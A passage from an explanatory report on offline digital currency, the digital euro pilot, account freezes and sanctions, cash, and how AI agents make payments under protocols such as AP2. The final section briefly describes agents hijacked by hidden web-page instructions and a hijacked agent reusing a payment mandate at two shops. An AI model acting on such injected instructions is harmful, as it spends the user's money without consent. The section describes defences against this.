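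This defence deters people who have something to lose, but does much less to deter someone with a stolen phone, a false identity or no money. Anna could have spent the €5 coin 200 times and taken €1,000 worth of goods before the bank worked out who she was.

### Stopping the cheat with a chip

The alternative is to prevent copying by keeping the money in a secure element, a chip that protects keys and balances even from the device's owner. Anna's phone can send the chip a request to pay Ben €5, but it cannot copy the money out of the chip. The chip deducts the €5 as part of the payment, so Anna cannot spend it again on flowers.

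Anna would then have to defeat the chip. Guiraud and colleagues describe three ways to do this. An attacker could extract the secret key and forge payments. They could also clone the whole wallet without understanding its contents and spend the same money from each clone. In a rollback, the attacker spends the money, restores the chip to its earlier state and spends the same money again.

Their framework matches each kind of threat to the tool that deals with it best:

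| Threat | Main tool | Is it harder to prevent offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else spends the user's money | Digital signatures | No |
| The user spends the same money twice | Secure hardware | Yes, much harder |
| Others learn what the user buys | Zero-knowledge proofs and blind signatures | Slightly |

Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware cannot replace one another. A signature proves that Anna approved a payment, but she can sign two payments with the same money. A zero-knowledge proof can hide a payment, but it does not show Dan whether she has already spent the same money at Ben's stall. Anyone who proposes an offline currency without secure hardware therefore has to explain what else prevents double-spending.

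Online payments require the public to trust the central bank to keep an accurate ledger, and offline payments that rely on chips also require it to trust the chips' designers, factories and suppliers. Guiraud and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could in most cases double-spend on a "potentially devastating scale", because it could build in a way to clone or roll back its own products. Their warning carries some weight because they work for one of the central banks developing the digital euro.

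Secure chips also make lost money hard to replace. Suppose Anna reports that a phone with €100 on it has fallen into a river, and the bank refunds the €100. If the phone is actually in a drawer, Anna now has €200. The bank cannot verify that the phone is gone, and it cannot block a phone that never connects. An offline currency that rules out double-spending therefore can't refund money from lost devices, so people who lose the phone lose the money, as they would with cash.

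### A prototype on two smart cards

Michalopoulos, Mack and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions*, built a working version at the universities of Toronto and Münster. They used two ordinary smart cards with secure elements and simulated the phones and bank terminals on a computer. A payment works like this:

1. The payee enters the amount, and the payee's card creates a random transaction number.
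2. The payer approves the request. Both cards check the amount against their limits, and the payer's card also checks its balance.
3. The cards exchange certificates to prove that they belong to the system and set up an encrypted channel.
4. The payer's card deducts the amount and then sends a message telling the other card to add it.
5. The payee's card checks the transaction number and adds the money, which its owner can spend immediately.

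A payment took about 4.8 seconds on average, including roughly 3.5 seconds for the third step. A faster version took 3.9 seconds, but anyone who later stole a card's permanent key might be able to read its earlier messages. Michalopoulos and colleagues consider these times comparable to existing payment systems. Five seconds is tolerable at a market stall but slow for a busy supermarket, and the tests did not include the time that real phones and their owners would add.

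The cards store a balance instead of individual coins, so a payment takes the same time however often the money has changed hands. The data doesn't grow with each transfer, as it does with the transferable coins, but there is also no trail that would expose a cheat. An attacker who extracted one card's key could make other cards add money that had never existed.

The prototype is used to test rules as well as speed. The central bank can limit the balance, the size of each payment and the total spent between connections. When a card reconnects, the bank can collect no data, the balance and the amounts of past payments, or a full record that includes the other party's identifier. Depending on the settings, the card could be nearly as private as cash or as revealing as a bank account. If the balance the bank calculates doesn't match the one on the card, the bank blocks the card.

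### The offline digital euro

The ECB also plans to rely on secure elements. Under the design in its *State of play on offline digital euro* (2024), users would load a phone or card while connected, drawing on a bank account, online digital euros or cash. They could do this on the phone itself or at a cash machine, bank branch or shop terminal. To pay, one person would enter an amount, the other would choose to receive, and they would touch their phones together. The devices would communicate by near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio used in contactless cards. The money would move from chip to chip, and the payee could spend it again offline.

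The user's bank or payment provider would see each loading and unloading, including the amount, time, account and a device identifier, but not the payments in between. If Anna loaded €100 on Monday, her bank would know about that but not about the flowers.

The ECB would still need some data to detect forgeries in returned money. It says the data should not directly identify anyone, and that the details depend on the technology. If each returned coin carried the identifier of the device that first loaded it, someone who combined the records could connect Anna to Dan's stall. Blind signatures could prevent that link.

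The ECB is considering three kinds of chip for phones, according to the ECB's *Progress on the preparation phase of a digital euro*:

- an embedded secure element, which is a separate chip inside the phone
- an integrated secure element, which is a protected area built into the phone's hardware
- an eSIM, the built-in chip that replaces a removable SIM card

All three can reach the top grade for resisting attackers under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security. The ECB has ruled out trusted execution environments, protected areas of a phone's main processor, because physical attacks can defeat them. It expects eSIMs to spread fastest, but they would need new standards so that people who change mobile operator don't lose access to their money.

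Ledger Insights reports that most smartphones and many wearables contain a secure element, but the phone's maker decides who may install software on it. In 2024 the ECB said that some manufacturers were restricting access to this chip or to NFC. A manufacturer could therefore block the offline digital euro on its phones, which no company can do with banknotes.

The ECB is also studying smart cards for people without smartphones. Ordinary cards have no power of their own, so a payment between two of them needs a pocket-sized, battery-powered "bridge device". The payer inserts a card and enters the amount, then the payee inserts a card to receive it. A card with its own battery would remove the need for the bridge but would cost more. In a Dutch central bank study that Michalopoulos and colleagues cite, smart cards were the most popular option for offline payments, chosen by 42 per cent of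 participants.

Offline digital euros would work without a network but would need a charged battery. They would help only people who had loaded some before the connection failed. During the Iberian blackout, people who already had cash could pay at any open shop, while most others could not get cash. Offline digital euros would create the same divide unless people used them often enough to keep some on their phones.

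### What the 2027 pilot will test

The ECB (2026) selected 36 payment providers for the pilot in July. The pilot will run for 12 months, and the central banks can extend it by up to six months. Participating central bank staff will use a "beta digital euro", which will not be legal tender, according to The Brussels Times.

The ECB's *FAQs on the digital euro pilot* (2026) lists four kinds of payment to test, and only one of them works offline:

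| Payment | Connection |
|---|---|
| Person to person, using a phone number or account identifier | Online |
| Person to person, by touching phones | Offline |
| Person to shop, by touching devices | Online |
| Person to online shop | Online |

The pilot therefore leaves out offline payments in shops, the kind that matters most in an outage, although it will prepare for them. An employee could send a colleague €5 with both phones disconnected, but would need a connection to buy lunch in the ECB canteen. To accept offline payments, a shop's terminal would need its own secure chip to hold the takings until it reconnected, according to the ECB's *Workshops with technical service providers* (2026). Terminals in the euro area come from many competing companies, and the ECB has said that some very old ones might need replacing.

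In the digital euro pilot, offline payments will work only on selected phone models, not on smart cards. The ECB's *Digital euro pilot business architecture* (2026) also provides for periodic online checks that nobody has tampered with the money on a phone. Holding limits will apply, but the ECB had not announced them as of September 2026. When the pilot ends, providers will have to remind users to move the money off their phones, because no one can collect it remotely.

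The pilot should show whether payments go through reliably and whether people remember to load money in advance. It can reveal little about fraud, because a few thousand central bank employees would have little to gain by hacking their own phones to copy test money. Criminals would have plenty of reason to attack a currency that shops across the euro area had to accept.

### Offline money already in use

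Ten countries, including China, India, Nigeria and Russia, have a CBDC that their citizens can use, according to a count that Nijsse and Pinto cite. As of May 2026, 41 pilots were under way worldwide. Few of these projects involve offline payments between two disconnected devices, and there is little data on how much people use them.

China has gone furthest, issuing e-CNY wallets on cards and SIM chips. Since January 2023, owners of some Android phones have also been able to pay by touching the phone to a terminal, even if it has no connection or its battery has run down. China's central bank counted 3.48 billion e-CNY payments, worth 16.7 trillion yuan, by the end of November 2025. That total combines online and offline payments, so it does not show whether people rely on e-CNY offline.

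India launched an offline version of its digital rupee in October 2025. In March 2025, about 10 billion digital rupees (roughly $120 million) were in circulation among some six million users, equal to about 0.03 per cent of the value of the country's banknotes. India also permits small offline payments in ordinary money. In 2023 its central bank allowed up to 500 rupees (about $6) per payment and 2,000 rupees in total before the payer had to reconnect. It later raised these limits to 1,000 and 5,000 rupees for UPI Lite, a small-payments wallet in the country's instant transfer system.

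Japan has much more experience with money stored on chips. Its prepaid transport and shopping cards, such as Suica, handled about 6 trillion yen of purchases in 2022. A Suica card holds at most 20,000 yen (well under €200), and shops must redeem the money they receive and cannot pass it on. A cheat would therefore gain little from each card, and the false money would quickly reach the company that runs the system.

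From 1995, people in the English town of Swindon could pass digital money directly between cards offline, though the ECB describes such transfers between devices as an innovation that does not yet exist in the market. They used Mondex, which the British bank NatWest developed, with a pocket device much like the ECB's proposed bridge. Mondex was never widely adopted. Neither Mondex nor Suica shows how a transferable currency would hold up once hundreds of millions of people used it and criminals had years to study its chips.

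### How secure chips have failed

Cannataci and colleagues doubt the ECB's plan mainly because of the history of secure hardware. They list many successful attacks on chips that their makers had presented as secure. Attackers have broken trusted execution environments with software alone, while attacks on secure elements have mostly required physical access to the chip. The need for physical access protects people from remote hackers, but it doesn't protect a currency from dishonest device owners, who have the chip and can take as much time as they want to attack it.

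Two recent cases involve the types of chip that the ECB is considering. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from secure chips made by the German manufacturer Infineon. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. The attack needed a few minutes with the opened device and about €11,000 of equipment. In 2025 the Polish company Security Explorations extracted the private key from an eSIM chip supplied by Kigen. It then cloned an Orange Poland subscription, so that a second device received the customer's calls and messages. Kigen issued a fix.

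Neither attack targeted digital money, and a payment wallet would have further protections. Still, the first shows that top-grade certification can miss a flaw for years, and the second shows that someone can clone what an eSIM is supposed to keep unique.

Secure chips have worked well in bank cards, but Cannataci and colleagues point out that a card mainly protects its owner's secrets from thieves, and owners have no reason to steal their own card details. Owners might want to exceed a card's offline limit, but each offline purchase includes the card number, so the bank can charge them for it. Offline digital euros would carry no name, and this cash-like privacy would make it safer for a cheat to spend the same money twice.

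Forged digital money would also spread more easily than forged notes. A counterfeiter has to print, transport and pass on every banknote, but once someone can copy a digital wallet, further copies cost almost nothing. The possible losses therefore depend on how many payments people make before anyone notices, rather than on how much money the system holds.

### Does the CAP theorem rule it out?

Cannataci and colleagues also argue that secure offline payments contradict the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later. According to the theorem, when computers that share data lose their connection to each other, they cannot guarantee both correct answers and an answer to every request. Each computer must either answer from data that may be out of date or refuse to answer.

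The theorem clearly applies to account money. If Anna has €100 in a bank account and two disconnected shops each let her spend it, the account ends up €100 short. To prevent this, at least one shop has to refuse the payment.

Being offline is much less of an obstacle to digital bearer money if all the devices are honest. Once Anna has loaded €100 onto a chip, the money is no longer in her account, and only that chip can spend it. When she pays Ben, only their two devices need to agree, and they are touching each other, so both can be offline without creating conflicting records. Banknotes work the same way. People have to be online to load the wallet because the central ledger and the chip must agree that the money has moved.

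Even honest devices can have this problem if the radio link fails halfway through a payment. In the Toronto and Münster prototype, the payer's card deducts the money before the payee's card adds it. If the message between them is lost, the money is temporarily on neither card. The cards can repeat the last step, but only if neither has started another payment. The designers accepted the risk of money going missing for a while so that an interruption could never create extra money.

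If Anna has cloned the chip, the theorem applies in full. The same €5 exists in two places, and neither Ben nor Dan can find out whether Anna has already spent it, so they can either refuse every offline payment or accept some bad ones.

Cannataci and colleagues are therefore right that software cannot detect a good clone until someone reconnects, but the theorem does not prove that the ECB's design must fail. The design depends on keeping each unit of money in one place, which is an engineering problem. Guiraud and colleagues similarly distinguish between protecting the wallet on a secure chip, which the chip can do, and making everyone's records agree, which it cannot.

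### Who loses when money turns out to be forged

In the market example, Clara ended up with the worthless coin. Unless Anna can repay the money, someone else has to bear the loss. If the central bank rejects the coin, Clara loses €5. If it accepts the coin, it has paid out twice for money it issued once. It could look for Anna instead, but the coin would then need to carry its history, which would make it larger and less private.

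According to Cannataci and colleagues, the ECB has said that the payment provider, the merchant or in some cases the consumer would be liable. They object that it has not explained who would compensate victims of offline fraud. The pilot does not settle the question. Providers will be liable to their customers under existing law and their own terms, while providers and central banks will owe each other compensation only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence.

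One option is to treat Clara like someone who accepts a counterfeit banknote. Central banks do not replace counterfeits, so the holder bears the loss. The euro area accepts this rule because counterfeits are rare. Its central banks withdrew about 554,000 in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. But the rule would be harsher on Clara, because she could have checked a banknote by feeling and tilting it, while the cloned coin passed every test the phone could run.

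The ECB plans several measures to reduce the damage, including limits on holdings. An untampered phone would refuse money above its limit, so a cheat could not give one person a large sum in copied coins. The limits do less to protect shops, whose terminals would have to hold a whole day's takings. A cap on each purchase would help protect them. With a cap of €50, a criminal who had spent €11,000 on equipment would need 220 purchases to recover the cost. An organised gang could manage that, but it would be a poor return for a lone cheat.

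When offline money returns to a bank, the central bank checks that it is genuine. The ECB calls this check the ultimate line of defence. It can stop forged money from becoming a bank balance, but only after the forger has received the goods. The central bank could then instruct honest devices to reject a cloned wallet, though each device would receive the instruction only when it reconnected. If a flaw affected a whole model of chip, the central bank might have to disable offline payments for everyone whose phone contained that chip until they bought a new one.

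The periodic online checks would limit how long copied money could be spent. If a wallet stopped working after seven days without a check, copies would be useful for a week at most, unless the attacker could also fake the check. However, honest people's wallets would also stop on the eighth day of an outage. The central bank could not tell disconnected phones that it had relaxed the rule, so it would have to choose the interval in advance. A country more worried about war or a major disaster than about forgery would do better with a longer interval.

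## Frozen accounts, payment surveillance and what cash can do

Regular online checks would let a central bank disable a forger's digital wallet. Banks, courts and governments can already block money in anyone's account in a similar way. When they do, the payment system works as designed, but the customer cannot pay.

### Who can stop a payment

A bank freezes an account by changing an entry in its own records. The issuer then declines any card payment sent for online authorisation. Transfers, direct debits and cash machine withdrawals stop too.

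The bank may be acting on its own suspicion or on somebody else's instructions:

| Who decides | Legal step | What stops | Where the customer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Suspends or ends the contract | The account and its cards | The bank, an ombudsman or a court |
| Card network | Applies its rules to an issuer, a shop or a whole country | Cards on that network | Usually only through the issuer or a court |
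| Court | Orders a bank to freeze a named account | That account | The same court or a higher one |
| Government | Issues an emergency order or a sanctions list | Accounts at all firms that must obey it | The courts, often long afterwards |
| Foreign sanctions authority | Forbids its own country's firms to deal with a named person | Cards on its networks, transfers through its banks, and accounts at other banks that fear it | The foreign authority or its courts |

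A card network's decision can affect millions of people. In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad. The cards kept working inside Russia because a national system processes domestic payments.

### Canada, February 2022

In early 2022 hundreds of vehicles converged on Ottawa and protesters blocked several border crossings, mainly over Covid-19 rules. On 14 February the Canadian government declared an emergency. An order the next day required banks, credit unions, insurers and other financial firms to stop serving anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in the banned protests. They also had to keep checking whether they held such a person's property and report any they found to the police or the intelligence service. Nobody could sue a firm that had followed the order in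 good faith.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* describes two ways that accounts were identified for freezing. The federal police, the RCMP, gave financial firms information on 57 people and organisations, and banks also used their own algorithms to look for accounts linked to the protests. The police files included details such as a person's height and whether they had witnessed another crime. Neither the banks nor the police wanted responsibility for the final decision. The bankers' association told the committee that police information was very hard to dispute, while the RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) put the onus on the banks to decide what to freeze.

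Firms froze at least 257 accounts, holding about C$7.8 million. According to a government answer in parliament, published on openparliament.ca, they froze about 280 products, including credit cards and lines of credit, with a total of C$7.9 million. Of that, C$3.8 million came from a single payment processor, so the other products held under C$15,000 each on average. Banks began releasing accounts on 21 February and had released them all by the 24th, according to evidence given to the Parliament of Canada (2022). The longest freezes under the order therefore lasted about nine days.

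Some of the people affected had not protested. Banks could freeze a joint account even if only one owner had taken part, and the finance department had to tell banks they could use their judgement to keep child support payments going. Wealthsimple, an investment company, said the order's wording forced it to freeze retirement savings, which were unlikely to fund a blockade. The bankers' association later suggested humanitarian exemptions. It also said banks had not used leaked lists of donors, though many people had feared they would.

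It is unclear whether the freezes helped to end the protest. A police witness had no figures when asked in parliament how many leaders had stood down because of them. Police cleared central Ottawa by force during the same week, so the effects of the two actions are hard to separate.

The court cases lasted much longer than the freezes. In February 2023, the judge who led the compulsory public inquiry accepted the government's view that the freezes were legal, according to Moneyness (2024), a blog on money and payments. The government had argued that Canada's constitutional protection against seizure covers only criminal investigations, and that it had frozen the accounts merely to discourage people from taking part. In January 2024, a Federal Court judge ruled that the emergency declaration was unlawful. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld that ruling on 16 January, finding that the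 government had not shown that existing laws were unable to deal with the situation.

The appeal court held that the searches that came before the freezes breached the right against unreasonable search. The order had made banks report customers' property to the authorities without a warrant, on the basis of a "reason to believe". The government has appealed again, and the Supreme Court will hear the case (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

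A legal win on principle has not yet helped everyone whose account was frozen. Banks froze three accounts belonging to Evan Blackman, a protester, and he asked a court to halt his prosecution because of the freezes. In November 2025 the court refused and convicted him of mischief and obstruction, according to *Evan Blackman appeals conviction arising from Freedom Convoy protest* by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a campaign group that supports his case. He has appealed.

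### Nigeria, 2020

In October 2020, large crowds in Nigeria protested against the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, a police unit that Nigerians accused of killings and extortion. On 4 November, a federal judge in Abuja let the central bank freeze for 90 days the accounts of 19 people and one company linked to the protests. The central bank said it suspected terrorist financing. The account holders had no hearing first, and some said their accounts had stopped working before the judge issued the order.

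The court lifted the freeze in February 2021 after the two sides agreed to end the case, so the judge never had to decide whether there was any evidence of terrorism. The Feminist Coalition, which paid for protesters' food, medical care and lawyers, had meanwhile moved its fundraising to bitcoin, a digital currency that people can hold without a bank.

In Canada, a campaign also raised 20.7 bitcoin, worth just over C$1 million, and the RCMP sent exchanges a list of 170 receiving addresses to block. Newton, a Canadian exchange, stopped customers from sending money to those addresses but told the finance committee that it could not freeze bitcoin in private wallets. However, every bitcoin payment appears on a public ledger, so the police could trace payments that no company could block. Cash leaves no such record, but someone has to carry it to recipients in Ottawa or Abuja.

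### The International Criminal Court

In 2020 the United States first sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crimes court in The Hague. It lifted those sanctions in 2021 but began imposing new ones in February 2025, objecting to the court's investigations of Israeli leaders and of alleged crimes by Americans in Afghanistan. By December 2025 it had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, according to *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*, an article on the legal news site Justice Info. By December 2026 nine of the court's 18 judges were under sanctions.

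American companies may not provide services to a listed person. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are American, so the judges lost their credit cards, even those from Dutch and Canadian banks. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, lost his Visa card when his bank cancelled it. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, still has a debit card and limited banking (Amos 2026, *There Are No Bricks Here*).

American rules do not bind European banks, but many apply them anyway. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, explains that the banks fear for their business in the United States. The day after the sanctions, a European bank told Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge who had been its customer for decades, that it was closing her account. Banks have refused euro transfers between two European accounts, and Guillou says colleagues have had payments fail because the recipient's bank declined them.

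Transfers can also be stopped on the way. Prost twice sent euros from the Netherlands to a bank in Britain, and both times the money was held before it arrived. She believes the British branch of Bank of America held it while acting as a correspondent bank, which passes payments between other banks. She was told by email that she could ask the US Treasury for a licence to get the money back, but she has refused to apply. A debt collector also pursued her over a road toll of about $15 that went unpaid because the transfer failed.

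Three judges, including Prost, sued the US government in June 2026. A New York court has since dismissed most of their claims but let them continue with one, that the sanctions cannot properly apply to judges. In October the United States extended the sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself and gave American businesses six months to cut ties with it (Quell, 2026, *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). Treasury licences keep the court running for now. Prost says the court can do its judicial work on paper but cannot pay salaries and pensions without a bank.

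Guillou wants the EU to bar European companies from applying the sanctions, and to build alternatives to Visa and Mastercard, including the digital euro. A digital euro would solve the card problem, since no American network would process the payment. Hohler would still need a provider, though, and a bank that closed her ordinary account might refuse her a digital euro account too, so the law would have to require some provider to accept her.

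### Closures that start with a computer model

Few people ever appear on a sanctions list. Far more lose an account because a bank suspects fraud or money laundering, and the suspicion usually starts with software. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank gives each new customer a risk score, based on things like occupation, nationality and expected income.
2. Software compares each payment with fixed rules or with a statistical model of past suspicious cases. Typical triggers are cash deposits just below a reporting threshold, or money that arrives and leaves on the same day.
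3. An alert goes to an employee, who dismisses it or reports the customer to the state's financial intelligence unit.
4. After one serious report or several lesser ones, the bank may decide that the customer isn't worth the risk and close the account.

Most money-laundering alerts are false because launderers are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its model flags 90 per cent of the launderers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 launderers and 9,990 other customers, so about eleven in twelve of the people flagged would be innocent.

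In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about the previous year. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, dismissing about 96 per cent of the alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and a report can be useful without a follow-up call, but banks seem to rarely learn whether their suspicions were right.

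Card fraud checks also produce many false alarms, but the customer can often clear one in seconds by confirming the purchase in an app. An account closure is much harder to undo. Many countries forbid banks to reveal that they have reported someone, since a warning would help criminals hide their money. The customer may therefore get a letter that gives no reason for the closure, and so have no way to rebut the accusation.

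A bank's incentives also favour closing the account. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion for failing to stop money laundering. Losing an innocent customer with a small balance costs a bank very little by comparison. Banks in Britain closed about 343,000 accounts in the year to 2022, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) released in 2023. The figures do not show how many of those customers were innocent, which is the most important number for judging the system.

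Regulators have examined political motives for closing accounts more closely than mistakes. After the bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage in 2023, the FCA questioned 34 firms, none of which reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's political views. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was more critical in its early findings on the nine largest, published in December 2025. It found that between 2020 and 2023 all nine had policies that restricted or delayed services to lawful businesses in sectors such as oil, firearms, tobacco and cryptocurrency. People had approved these written policies, so the findings provide little evidence of how accurate the banks' models are.

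Customers who lose an account can complain to the bank and then, in Britain, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. British rules made in 2025 require banks to give 90 days' notice and a proper explanation before closing accounts opened from 28 April 2026, although banks can act faster when they suspect serious crime. EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic account, unless opening one would break money-laundering rules. EU data protection law also lets people contest a significant decision that a computer made alone, but this right does not apply if an employee genuinely reviews each case.

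### What cash covered

Nobody seems to have counted how much cash people used in any of these cases, but the length of each freeze gives a fair idea of how far it could have gone:

| Case | Length | What cash could cover | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Up to about nine days | Food and fuel | Direct debits, child support from a frozen account, savings |
| Nigeria | About three months | Food and transport, for people with enough at home | Savings, a company's payroll, donations from far away |
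| ICC | Since 2025, and continuing | Purchases in shops | Flights, hotels, online orders, transfers abroad |

Cash would have worked best in the Canadian freeze. A household with a week's spending in notes could have bought food for most of the freeze, and banks released the accounts before rent fell due on 1 March. In Nigeria, the same household would have run out of cash about twelve weeks before the freeze ended. A freeze, like a power cut, stops cash withdrawals, so people could spend only what they had taken out beforehand.

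During an account freeze, unlike a blackout, the rest of the economy keeps working. The customer's neighbours can still withdraw cash and lend it, an employer can pay wages in notes where the law allows it, and shops have power and change. Cash lets other people help without anyone's approval, and banks have no record of which neighbour did so. This helps a protester's family, but it equally helps a gang whose accounts a court has frozen for good reason.

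Cash solves only a small part of the judges' problem. Prost told Amos that shopping isn't really the difficulty. She cannot order a taxi through an app, book a hotel or be sure that a bill will be paid. Guillou, who is 50, said that he could remember how people managed in the 1990s, but that the same sanctions would be a "civil death" for a 25-year-old who lives online.

Keeping more savings in cash would give more protection, but thieves can take cash, a fire can destroy it, and deposit insurance doesn't cover it. Police in many American states can also seize cash they suspect is linked to crime, without charging its owner.

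### The case against anonymous money

The strongest evidence against cash concerns tax. The IRS, the American tax authority, estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They fail to report about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports, such as the earnings of many small businesses. Cash is a large part of that second category because cash payments leave no third-party record.

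The Greek government's 2015 limits on cash withdrawals created something close to an experiment, because many people switched to cards. George Hondroyiannis and Dimitrios Papaoikonomou, economists at the Bank of Greece, estimated in 2017 that each extra percentage point of consumer spending paid by card raised VAT revenue by about 1 per cent. Shops could not hide card sales from the tax authority as some had hidden cash sales.

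Cash also attracts crime. Between 1997 and 1998 the American state of Missouri replaced welfare cheques, which people had to cash, with a payment card, county by county. Richard Wright, a criminologist, and five colleagues found that overall crime fell by 9.8 per cent after the change, with drops in burglary, assault and theft. The people who had been carrying the cash were poor, a group that campaigners for cash often want to protect.

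Cash helps organised crime too. A British police agency concluded in 2010 that criminals held more than 90 per cent of the €500 notes in the country, and the ECB later stopped issuing them. One of the networks in the TD Bank case laundered over $470 million, largely by depositing cash at branches, and gave staff gift cards to ignore it. Cash also weakens sanctions that most people would consider justified. About $2.3 billion in dollar and euro notes entered Russia after the United States and the EU banned such exports, according to customs records that reporters obtained in 2024.

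### How much would a ban on anonymity achieve?

Defenders of cash point out that criminals use bank accounts too. Around €200 billion of largely suspicious money passed through accounts at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015, all of them held in somebody's name. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money in the financial system. Account records help catch criminals only if somebody acts on them, though the seizure rate does not account for criminals whom the records deter.

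The link between cash and tax evasion is also weaker across countries than the Greek result suggests. The Austrian economist Friedrich Schneider has repeatedly estimated that Austria's shadow economy is smaller than Sweden's as a share of national income, although Austrians pay in cash far more often. These estimates are rough, but they fit the view that tax rates, trust and inspections matter as well as the means of payment.

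Some economists would keep cash but remove the large notes. Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard, in *The Curse of Cash* (2016), proposed phasing out $100 and $50 notes while leaving small ones in circulation. Every dollar note weighs about a gram, so a million dollars weighs 10 kilograms in hundreds and 50 in twenties. Shoppers would hardly notice the change, but smugglers would have a much bulkier load to carry. The same reasoning supports a limit on cash purchases, such as the SEK 10,000 ceiling the Riksbank wants. EU law already applies this reasoning to anonymous prepaid cards, which can hold at most €150.

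A threshold works well against money laundering but poorly against tax evasion. Laundering €1 million in payments of under €50 would take more than 20,000 payments. But a hairdresser who charges €40 and sees 15 customers a day takes €600 a day, or about €130,000 over 220 working days, without any payment above €50. Governments can address this kind of evasion by requiring businesses to record their cash sales. Sweden has required most businesses that take cash to use certified cash registers since 2010, and its tax agency estimated that this brought in about SEK 3 billion a year. The registers record each sale but not the customer's name.

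Small anonymous payments also fit what sanctions law already permits. When the EU freezes someone's assets, national authorities can release money for food, rent, medicine and other basic needs if the person applies. A few hundred euros in notes would let that person buy food and medicine while waiting for an answer, but would usually not cover rent.

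## How AI agents make payments

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through other software. It cannot hand over banknotes the way a person with a frozen account still can, so to pay it needs a card or digital wallet that someone has let it use. Since 2025, payment and technology companies have been building ways to give an agent that permission without giving it access to the whole account.

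The main difficulty is proving consent. Online payment systems generally take a click on "buy" as a sign that the customer agreed. When an AI agent clicks, the bank can't tell whether the customer wanted this purchase, the agent misunderstood, or a hidden instruction on a web page hijacked the agent.

### One purchase, step by step

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common set of rules for such purchases. Its central tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed. Suppose Maria asks an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes if the price falls to $200 or less, without checking with her again. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a card purchase would go roughly like this:

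1. **Instruction.** The agent turns Maria's request into a list of conditions: which shoes, which shops, at most $200, which card and an expiry time.
2. **Consent.** A separate screen, which no AI controls, shows Maria the conditions. She approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs two "open" mandates, one about the goods and one about the payment. Both name the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them.
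3. **Choice.** The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends it a signed order with the item and the price.
4. **Commitment.** The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact order with its own key.
5. **Limited credential.** The company that holds Maria's card details, such as a wallet provider, checks the signatures and the conditions. It then releases a token, a substitute card number that works only for this purchase.
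6. **The issuer's check.** The shop confirms that the order matches the mandate about the goods, and its payment provider checks the one about the payment. The request then goes to the issuer for online authorisation, sometimes with a marker that an agent made it. The issuer can approve, decline or ask Maria for more proof.
7. **Record.** The shop and its payment provider return signed receipts, which the parties can use in a dispute.

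If Maria is present at the checkout, she signs the final order herself and the agent needs no open mandate. A shop that is unsure about an agent's order can also require her to sign it.

AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent agents from being hijacked, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary program code, not an AI model, must check the mandates. If hijacked, Maria's agent could at worst buy the listed shoes from a listed shop for up to $200. A user can also cap total spending, the number of purchases and how often they happen. In the documentation's sample mandates, the permission lasts one hour.

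A hijacked agent could double-spend by presenting Maria's open mandate to two shops. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from reusing a mandate without a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The wallet provider or card network may also reject the second purchase, but it can spot the overlap only if it receives both requests.

AP2 splits the mandates partly for privacy. The shop receives the one about the goods, and the payment companies receive the one about the money. However, the agent's provider may learn what Maria asked for and which shoes she rejected, information a card network never sees.

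### Cards that only an agent can use

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives an agent less freedom. The customer chooses the goods in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time for that one order, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. OpenAI sends these limits to the shop's payment provider, which returns a token for OpenAI to pass to the shop. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes each of these payments single-use. The shop remains the seller and processes the payment as it would for any other order.

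Under the Visa Intelligent Commerce programme, the company behind an agent must register with Visa before the agent can pay. The customer then enrols a card and confirms ownership with a one-time code and a passkey, a digital key on their phone or computer. The customer uses the passkey again to approve a spending rule for a specific purchase, according to Basis Theory's developer guide, *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*.

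The agent must then collect the card credentials from Visa's servers, and Visa validates the agent's signature when it does so. The agent can type the credentials into a shop's ordinary guest checkout, so some shops need no new software. Afterwards, the agent reports what happened, as Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* describes.

In Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, the customer's bank asks Mastercard for a token that limits how much the agent can spend in a session, where it can shop and how long the session lasts, according to Eco, a stablecoin company. Mastercard checks these limits before approving or declining each payment. In March 2026 Mastercard also published Verifiable Intent, which creates signed proof of what the customer authorised. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Verifiable Intent is compatible with AP2.

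### Payments of a fraction of a cent

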